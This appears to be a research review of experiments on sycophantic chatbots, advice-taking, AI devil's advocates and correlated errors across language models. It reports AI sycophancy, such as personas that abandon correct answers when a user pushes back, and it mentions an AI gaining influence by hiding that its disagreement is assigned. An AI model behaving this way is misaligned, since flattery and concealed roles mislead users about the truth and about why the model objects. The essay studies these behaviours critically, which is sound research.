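The chats in the decision experiment were much shorter than the conversations that have caused the most concern. Chandra and colleagues simulated up to 100 exchanges on one question. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot before moving on to a different task. The chatbot's effect did not change noticeably between the first and tenth tasks, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if someone returned to the same belief for weeks.

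Regular use may affect people's relationships as well as their decisions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that these effects on relationships develop over time, and an hour-long experiment could not detect them.

Most of the tasks could affect participants' bonuses, but usually by only a few dollars, and only one of their ten decisions counted. People also had little reason to defend their first leaning, since the problem was unfamiliar and they had stated the leaning only moments earlier. They might be less open to counterarguments about their politics, health or marriage. Batista and Griffiths note that the chatbot may also behave differently on such subjects, because developers train models to avoid offending people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026)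 found that even a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict did harm.

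## Why people approve of advisers who agree with them

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no sign of liking extra flattery when they made economic decisions. People may welcome agreement more when they have quarrelled with someone and want to know who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people and published the results in *Science* in March 2026.

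### Being told you were right

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read an AI's reply that either affirmed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. They wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. A second experiment repeated this with 801 people, half of whom were told that a human had written the reply.

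In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on scales that ran up to seven:

| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI label | Real conflict |
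|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to make amends.

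A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Labeling a reply as written by a human rather than an AI also made no detectable difference to either, though people thought the reply was better and more trustworthy when they believed a human had written it.

The experiments had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments therefore compared an approving adviser with a disapproving one, and the disapproval probably caused some of the difference in results. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot condemned people whatever they had done, and nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to feel they were in the right. The imagined disputes give a better indication of accuracy because affirmation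 moved people away from the forum's verdict, though that verdict is only an opinion.

The difference in approval was also fairly small for such an extreme contrast. After eight rounds, people whose chatbot treated their behaviour as morally unacceptable rated its responses less than half a point lower than people whose chatbot took their side. Participants apparently liked agreement without recognising it as flattery. They called the affirming chatbot "objective" and "fair", and in the 2025 version they mentioned objectivity about equally often for both chatbots.

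### Ordinary chatbots and chatbots told to flatter

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* includes a comparison with an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. According to a Particle.news summary, *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots told to validate users left people with more extreme and more certain views than chatbots given no special instructions. They also led people to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These effects come from added flattery, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot has the same influence.

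People enjoyed the disagreeable chatbots less and were less keen to use them again. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes Rathje and colleagues warning of AI "echo chambers". But an extreme political view is not necessarily mistaken, so these experiments measure certainty and liking better than they measure accuracy.

### One model with four personalities

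In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested whether people would prefer a chatbot that flattered them less than usual. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which they call personas. The baseline had no added instructions. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic persona was told to look for ways the user might be right and to criticise very gently. The strongly sycophantic persona was told to agree with the user even if that made its answers less accurate.

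Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. On general knowledge questions, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time, so the instructions had not changed what the model knew. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Because the simulated user argued for wrong answers, a persona could score well through stubbornness as easily as through good judgment, and the test doesn't show whether the objective persona would change its mind when a user was right.

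In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one persona about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 other people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. They drafted each email alone, got feedback from one persona at least twice and revised the draft themselves. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which persona had given the feedback.

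| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion rating | Discussions that lowered confidence | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People in the discussion study liked the objective persona least. On five-point scales, after adjustment for differences between participants, they rated it below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They also rated it below both sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction.

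Yet people changed their opinions about equally often whichever persona they talked to. The objective persona lowered people's confidence in more discussions than the baseline did, which is the clearest sign that it made them think again. This evidence is uncertain, because the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). On average, people were more confident after the discussions than before. None of the three proposals has a correct answer, so changes in opinion or confidence can't show whether people's judgment improved.

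The emails give a better measure of quality, but they also showed no detectable difference between the personas. People who had the objective persona lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but did not produce better emails. The writing task may have been too easy to show much difference. The estimates rule out a large advantage for any persona over the baseline, but not one of 0.15 points, half the average improvement from all the feedback.

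Naveed and Fain use the term "accuracy-approval gap" for the mismatch between how reliable a persona is and how much people like it. But they measured reliability and approval in different tasks, so no participant saw the objective persona defend a fact and then rated it lower for doing so. People might think less of an adviser if they could see that it had given in to a false claim. The personas also differed in tone as well as in how much they agreed with people, so participants may have disliked the way the objective persona expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself.

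Approval did not rise steadily with sycophancy. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline was already very agreeable. For example, when a user said they liked a piece of work, the baseline gave more positive feedback than it otherwise would in 95% of the comparisons that were not tied, compared with 65% for the objective persona. People may notice when an AI is less agreeable than they are used to, but extra agreement may do little to raise their approval.

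### Using agreement to judge an adviser

Vanity is not the only reason to approve of an adviser who agrees. Someone who never learns the right answers can still compare an adviser's answers with her own, and under some conditions this comparison is informative. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and the two make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

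agreement rate = *a*·*b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The better adviser agrees with her more often, but a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy produces a difference of only 8 points in agreement. If the judge is only guessing, she will agree with every adviser half the time and learn nothing about their accuracy from how often they agree with her.

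She can do better by weighing each disagreement by her confidence in her own answer, so that it counts heavily against an adviser when she is almost certain and hardly at all when she is guessing. She can then also discover that an adviser is more accurate than she is, which she could never learn if she treated every disagreement as the adviser's mistake.

A person can't judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agrees with her if its answers depend on hers. If she is right 70% of the time, an adviser that repeats her answers is also right 70% of the time but always agrees with her. A perfect adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time, so if she judged by agreement alone, she would prefer the one that repeats her answers.

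Pescetelli and Yeung created a milder version of this problem. Forty-six people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. After each judgment, participants heard one of four virtual advisers and could revise their answer and confidence. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

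The advisers were right about 80% or 60% of the time and, separately, agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. To separate accuracy from agreement, the researchers controlled how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. The rates they chose imply the following:

| Adviser | Chance the participant was right if the adviser agreed | Chance the participant was right if the adviser disagreed |
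|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreed often | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, agreed less often | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, agreed often | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, agreed less often | 75% | 63% |

Participants started with a 70% chance of being right, so agreement from the inaccurate adviser who agreed often should have made them very slightly less confident. The accurate adviser who agreed less often was far more useful, because this adviser's objections usually meant the participant had made a mistake.

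When people received no feedback, their ratings of the advisers depended on how often each one agreed with them, and accuracy made no detectable difference. When they received feedback, accuracy affected their ratings most, but they still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

Even without feedback, people moved their final answers further towards the accurate advisers, though agreement had a stronger effect and the effect of accuracy was only just significant. A model that weighted agreement by the participants' own confidence could also identify the more accurate advisers. People may therefore have had some sense of an adviser's accuracy that did not show in their ratings. With only 23 people in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain.

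### Choosing between an echo and an accurate adviser

Rating an adviser highly is different from choosing to hear from that adviser again. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) studied this choice in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants first worked with two advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear on each question. Some judged dots, and others answered questions about the dates of historical events.

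When the advisers differed mainly in how often they agreed with people, those without feedback chose the adviser who agreed more for 61% of the dot questions and 63% of the history questions. People who got feedback on the history questions chose that adviser 52% of the time, which shows no clear preference, but the difference between the two history groups was not statistically significant.

In one experiment, people estimated the year of an event with advice from two advisers. One usually gave a year close to the true one, and the other usually gave a year close to the participant's own guess. In the first phase, advice from the accurate adviser reduced people's average error by 9.7 years, compared with 1.5 years for the agreeing adviser. Participants who received no feedback still chose the agreeing adviser 51% of the time. Those who received feedback did so only 17% of the time, the strongest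 preference for the accurate adviser in any of the nine experiments.

The 51% is an average across people who chose very differently. Some always chose the echo, some always chose the accurate adviser, and others chose a mix of the two. If everyone had judged advisers by agreement alone, the echo should have been chosen far more often, so people must also have used other signs or wanted a second opinion. Still, Jaquiery and Yeung show that a useless adviser can compete with an excellent one when nobody tells people the right answers, because many will keep returning to an adviser who repeats their own guess.

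### When agreement did not increase demand

Economists have theorized that if clients take agreement with common opinion as a sign of competence, experts can win more business by telling clients what they already believe. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested the clients' side of this theory on 307 people at the Toulouse School of Economics in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*.

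Participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. They knew that six or seven of the balls were green and the rest blue. In the simplest version, they received advice from a robot that was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice was free. Participants then decided whether to pay 5 points for the same robot's advice about a second ball. A correct guess earned 500 points. They did not find out whether the first advice had been right until after the second guess.

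With seven green balls in the jar, a perfect robot says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a robot that says "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect (0.7 ÷ 1.2). Its next piece of advice has a 79% chance of being right and is well worth 5 points. A robot that says "blue" has a 38% chance of being perfect (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Its next piece of advice has a 69% chance of being right, slightly below the 70% a participant would get by always guessing green. A perfectly logical participant would therefore buy more advice only from a robot that had said "green".

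Participants bought advice equally often whichever colour the robot had named first. With seven green balls and one robot, they bought it about half the time. Depending on the version, between 22% and 34% of participants either always bought all the advice on offer or never bought any.

Bregolin and colleagues also asked 99 of the participants how likely the robot was to be perfect. With seven green balls, the average answer was 4.8 percentage points higher after "green" than after "blue", when it should have been about 21 points higher. With six green balls, there was no significant difference. About half of these participants gave the same average answer after either colour. Those who thought more highly of the robot were no more likely to buy its advice. The participants used the advice when guessing the colour of the ball, but drew few conclusions from it about the robot.

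This counts against the idea that advice makes people want more whenever it fits their expectations. But it is a weak test of flattery. The participants knew the number of coloured balls but had no opinion to defend, and they had not yet made a guess when the robot first spoke. They also had only one piece of advice to go on, whereas people in the dot experiments heard each adviser dozens of times. Bregolin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Schoar and Sun in which participants did have views on whether to pick investments actively or follow the market, and rated financial advice more highly when it matched those views.

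People may also care more about an adviser's reasons than about its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option, for instance telling someone devoted to family to take the promotion because the money would help support the family. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

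When choosing an adviser, people most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended against the option they were expected to favour (40% of choices). Park and colleagues inferred that option from a questionnaire about values, so this adviser may sometimes have recommended what the person actually wanted. Even so, the result suggests that an adviser can disagree with people and keep their approval if it appeals to their values. The preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks, including tasks the AI would do on their behalf.

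### What users' ratings can teach a model

Cheng and colleagues think that training language models for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made them more appeasing. They also argue that companies have little reason to reverse this if agreement brings users back.

The evidence supports part of this argument. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, a developer who kept whichever persona people rated highest would have rejected the objective one. The ratings also gave no reason to choose the strongly sycophantic persona over the baseline, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's result. Users therefore seem to object to losing agreement more than they seek extra agreement, at least in ordinary decisions and debates. Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so their results cannot show whether personal conflicts are different.

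Users' weak demand for extra flattery does little to protect accuracy. The strongly sycophantic persona was far less accurate under pressure than the baseline, yet people who discussed policy with them rated them about equally. A developer who relied on such ratings would have missed the difference in accuracy. Ratings from factual tasks might reveal more, but only if users could tell when the model was wrong.

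Jaquiery and Yeung's results suggest asking users for ratings after they know how the advice turned out, since feedback changed an even split into a strong preference for accuracy. This would be easiest for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a repair worked or a forecast came true. It would not fully remove the bias, because Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gave some extra credit to advisers who agreed with them even with feedback. It would also be difficult for the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, because someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may never find out what an apology would have done.

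## Advisers who argue against the user

Advice can correct a mistake only if it differs from what the judge already thinks. Advice that differs a lot could correct a large mistake, but people tend to give it less weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured this tendency in experiments on historical dates.

### When advice is far from the judge's own estimate

In one experiment, 48 people estimated the years of 24 events. A computer then showed them another person's estimate, which it picked from a pool of 120 by its distance from their own. Near advice was 24 years away on average, intermediate advice 50 and far advice 94. The table gives the weight of advice:

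| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with more accurate first estimates | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| People with less accurate first estimates | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Only the more accurate group gave distant advice less weight, and they had some reason to. Their first estimates were wrong by 35 years on average, so when an adviser was 94 years away, the adviser had probably made the large error. The less accurate group missed by 64 years on average and gained more from advice, which reduced their error by 27%, compared with 6% for the more accurate group.

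People can give advice a low weight and still move a long way towards it. In Yaniv's next experiment, a computer generated advice for 76 people by adding a fixed number of years to their estimates or subtracting it from them. The more accurate group moved about 5 or 6 years towards advice that was 18 years away, and about 17 years towards advice that was 72 years away. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, also found in six experiments that people moved further when the advice was further away, though not always in proportion. When the advice was very near, people often kept their own estimate, so they gave the advice little weight on average, but it made them more confident.

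Disagreement alone did little for accuracy when the advice wasn't based on knowledge. Yaniv invented advice that pointed towards the truth half the time and away from it the other half. People gave the helpful advice somewhat more weight, but their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4. When the advice had come from real people, the average error had fallen from 50.1 years to 40.2.

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners (GPs) to estimate the risk of bowel cancer for 20 invented patients from written descriptions. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator based on the records of 2.5 million patients, and could revise their own. On average, their first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points, and they moved 10.2 points towards it. The average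 weight of advice was 0.54, compared with 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

The calculator's influence fell only slightly as its estimate got further from the GP's. Each extra point of difference moved the GP's estimate by about another 0.8 points when the two were close, and by about 0.6 when they were 50 points apart. Responses varied a lot around this average. GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the calculator's in 27%.

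Pálfi and colleagues think the ideal weight for such a calculator is close to 1, so even these GPs probably gave it too little weight. But the patients were invented, so moving towards the calculator was an improvement only if the calculator was right. The GPs had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to advice from one.

### Three reasons for disagreeing

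An AI adviser can disagree with a user because its evidence supports another answer, or because someone has instructed it to object. QCancer gave a different risk estimate from a GP's when the patient's age, symptoms and history supported one. Yaniv's computer gave everyone an answer that differed from their own, whatever they had said. An AI adviser can also keep an answer it has already given when the user pushes back.

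Disagreeing based on evidence, disagreeing by assignment and holding a position all look like the opposite of sycophancy, but they affect accuracy differently. If the AI has some skill, disagreement based on evidence is more likely when the user is wrong. Assigned disagreement is equally likely whether the user is right or wrong. An AI that holds its position keeps its initial answer, even if that answer is wrong.

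### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

In 1587, the Catholic Church began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. Organisations later borrowed the idea, using a "devil's advocate" to argue against a group's preferred option so that the group examines it properly. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement.

In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes her first test comparing a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate. Participants in groups of four used computers to discuss how much compensation to award for an injured person's pain and suffering. All of them initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a much larger sum, either as a sincere opinion or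 because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. The dissenter used the same arguments in both versions. Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when people know what the advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same objections in every group. Some participants believed that the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. Others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Of these, some were told that the accomplice privately agreed with the objections, some were told that the accomplice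 disagreed, and some were told nothing about the accomplice's view. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any version of the devil's advocate. An advocate known to agree with the objections did no better than one known to disagree.

Since the objections were scripted, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

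Neither experiment measured accuracy. A sum for pain and suffering has no correct value, and a longer list of solutions doesn't guarantee a better choice. A devil's advocate could also be worse than a sincere dissenter but still better than having no dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, who found that people made better judgments with a devil's advocate than without one.

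Groups that agree from the start may look mainly for information that supports their shared view, a bias that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied in 2002. According to De Dreu and Weingart, Schulz-Hardt's team found that groups made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the effect of sincere disagreement by asking 135 groups to choose the best of four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that started out divided found the right candidate significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and they did better still when one member had favoured the right candidate.

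A dissenter who is wrong can still help a group, probably because the argument leads people to share what they know. An AI that has seen only the same facts as the group has no new ones to add, but it can point out facts that people have overlooked.

### A language model as devil's advocate

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that groups rely too much on AI recommendations, even more than individuals do. They hoped the model's objections would make groups more careful without putting any member in an awkward position.

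The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, most with three members. Each group saw profiles of eight criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

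GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, played the devil's advocate in four versions. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. For each target, one version posted only three short criticisms at the start, while the other joined the discussion and replied whenever a member argued for the prediction it opposed. Sometimes the model raised specific objections, such as whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. At other times it asked for facts that the profile did not contain, such as how serious the alleged offence was.

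Only the version that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations. Because each decision was either right or wrong, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a decision in eight. The result is fragile because its p-value was 0.047 and, with four versions to compare, chance alone could produce at least one such result up to about a fifth of the time.

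The devil's advocate also did not clearly help where groups most needed it. The gain came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, and none of the four versions significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate might help more if it had information about which kinds of defendants were missing from that data, because it would then have a basis for objecting to some predictions more than others.

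Arguing against the group's own majority had no detectable effect on accuracy. The successful version argued mostly against RiskComp, a separate prediction model, and opposed group members only when they agreed with it. People may find it easier to give up a machine's prediction than their own, but the difference between the two targets was only suggestive (p = 0.064). RiskComp was also right only a little more than half the time, so objections to it were more useful than objections to a better model would be.

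Members of the most accurate groups rated their own success lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups where the devil's advocate had criticised RiskComp only at the start. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument caused discomfort. Some people stopped listening when the model repeated itself.

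### Reconsidering without a right answer

Two studies from 2026 tested newer kinds of AI objector on tasks with no correct answer. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students each drafted and then revised a proposal to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. Before revising, some students reviewed their work alone, and some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest faced an AI agent that raised four objections on behalf of residents, city staff and others, and then four more after the student responded.

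Students who used the written steps and students who faced the agent both reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements to their proposals, than students who worked alone. The agent led students to add and discard more ideas than the written steps did. The questions in the written steps therefore provided part of the benefit without an opponent. Han and Martelaro counted changes to the proposals, but more changes do not necessarily make a website better.

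In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people who disagree with their seniors. Twenty-four groups of four discussed decisions such as whom to promote. Each group had three "senior" members in the majority and one "junior" member in the minority. In one condition, an AI raised its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In another, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

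The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. The private channel increased junior members' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. It also hid the sincerity of the junior member's objection, which is the feature Nemeth found to matter most, because the seniors saw only another message from a machine whose role was to object. Lee and colleagues did not set out to test whether either system improved the decisions.

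### One AI adviser and forty claims

Fewer studies have tested individuals who face a single opposing AI and then give an answer that can be scored. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true or false, could ask for advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct answer, a step-by-step explanation, questions that probed the evidence, and a deliberately misleading style that the researchers compare to a devil's advocate.

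Accuracy rose most with advisers that gave direct answers or step-by-step explanations. It also rose modestly with the misleading adviser and with one that used deliberate absurdities to provoke distrust. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that bad advice makes people examine the claim more carefully. But participants learned the right answer after every claim and could recognize each adviser by its picture and number. They could have worked out which adviser was misleading and done the opposite of what it advised, as some of Li and Steyvers's participants learned to do with reversed confidence scores.

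Each style also had its own five claims, so differences between the claims could explain the different results for each style. The researchers had written the advice beforehand, so it opposed participants only when they held the opposite view.

The final question in Jones and colleagues' first experiment is a more direct test, because the LLM always contradicted the participant. The LLM made people more confident but no more accurate.

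### Why objecting to everything costs accuracy

On a question with two possible answers, an AI that always argues against the person's answer is wrong whenever the person is right. Whether it should stay silent then depends only on how often the person is right. Given the rates at which people changed their answers in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, always objecting lowers accuracy if the person is right more than 55% of the time. With the rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets, the threshold is 63%. If people can't tell good objections from bad ones, it is 50%, so always objecting helps only people who are right less than half the time.

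An AI that objects only when its own answer differs does much better. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and they make their errors independently. The AI then objects to 38% of the person's answers. The person ends up right this often:

| | People follow 78% of right and 63% of wrong advice | People follow 34% of right and 20% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
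| AI never objects | 70% | 70% |
| AI objects when its own answer differs | 80% | 75% |
| AI objects to every answer | 49% | 66% |

The automatic objector does harm even though people follow its right advice more often than its wrong advice. The person starts with 70 right answers in every 100, so the objector has 70 chances to talk them out of a right answer and only 30 to correct a wrong one. Persuasiveness increases this harm, but it makes an AI that objects selectively more useful. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to convince the groups in Chiang and colleagues' study, which limited both the harm and the good it could do. A current model in the same role could do more harm and more good.

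Based on the same numbers, people may have a good reason to treat sincere dissent differently from automatic dissent. When the selective AI objects, the chance that the person is right falls from 70% to 37%, even before the AI gives an argument. The chance stays at 70% when the automatic objector objects, because it would have objected either way. Someone who knows that an adviser has to object should ignore the objection itself and judge only the arguments. Nemeth's participants could have been responding partly to this difference.

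An AI could gain influence by hiding that its disagreement is assigned. Jones and colleagues gave an LLM an answer to defend without telling participants, who therefore had good reason to treat its objection as evidence that they were wrong. Chiang and colleagues instead told participants that a devil's advocate would join the discussion and marked its messages with a red skull. Disclosing the role is more honest and lets people discount the objection, but it may also bring back the weakness that Nemeth found in human devil's advocates.

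The calculation covers only a question with two answers and a person who either switches or doesn't. It leaves out the benefit that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, where a dispute leads a group to a third answer nobody had proposed. An assigned objector may be most useful when people still have options to find and facts to share, and least useful when they already have a good answer.

### Holding a position under pressure

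If the user argues back after an AI disagrees, the AI should decide whether to give in by considering who is more likely to be correct, not by following a fixed rule. In the example above, the AI is right in 63% of its disagreements with the user, so it should keep its answer but become less sure of it. If the user were a specialist who was right 90% of the time, the AI would be right in only 31% of disagreements and should give way at once. Repeating a claim doesn't change either probability, but presenting a new fact or pointing out a flaw in the AI's reasoning can.

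Experiments have mostly tested firmness when one side is known to be wrong. When a simulated user pressed the model to accept a misconception, Naveed and Fain's objective persona, which users liked least, kept far more right answers than their strongly sycophantic one. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 followed its instructions and defended wrong answers just as firmly. A model that never yields would do well in Naveed and Fain's test, but it would harm users by arguing against them when they were right.

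A better test would include users who are right and users who are wrong, and would vary whether they give a good reason or only insist. It would measure how much more often the AI changes its answer when it should than when it shouldn't. This is the same quantity as discrimination in a human judge, except that the AI is receiving the advice.

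## When several advisers agree

A user who doubts an AI's objection can ask two other AIs the same question. If all three give the same answer, she will probably feel surer of it. How much surer she should be depends on whether the three tend to make the same mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose *n* equally accurate advisers each estimate a quantity and the judge averages their estimates. The error variance of the average, as a share of a single adviser's, is

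1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If the errors are unrelated, averaging three advisers leaves 33% of the variance and averaging five leaves 20%. If *ρ* is 0.6, averaging three leaves 73% and averaging five leaves 68%. Even averaging a thousand would leave 60%, because averaging can't remove an error that all the advisers share.

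On a question with two equally likely answers, independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time provide evidence in a simple way. Each one who supports an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and each one who opposes it divides the odds by the same amount. Only the margin between the two sides matters:

| Advisers' answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One adviser, or a split of 2–1 or 3–2 | 70% |
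| 3–0 or 4–1 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 99% |

A 3–2 majority is no better than a single adviser, and a 4–1 majority is as convincing as three advisers who all agree.

If the advisers are copies of one another, they are right 70% of the time however many of them agree. Most real cases fall between copies and fully independent advisers. Suppose that on 40% of questions all the advisers rely on the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they work independently, each with the same 70% accuracy. When three advisers agree, they are right 78% of the time, but when five agree, they are right only 76% of the time. Five independent advisers seldom all agree, so when five do, they have probably used the same source.

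People seem to notice agreement more than where it came from. In 2009, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's opinions. Some opinions were independent and often conflicted, while others depended on one another and so agreed more. The dependent opinions left people more confident but less accurate, which the researchers attributed to "spurious consensus".

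A user can create a false consensus by telling every chatbot what she already thinks. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots tend to favour a user's stated leaning, so three that agree with her may only be repeating her view. She would learn more by asking each of them without stating her view.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap may come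 from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Newer models still make similar errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of four tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Choosing models from different companies rather than the same one lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46 on the mixed tests and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder test.

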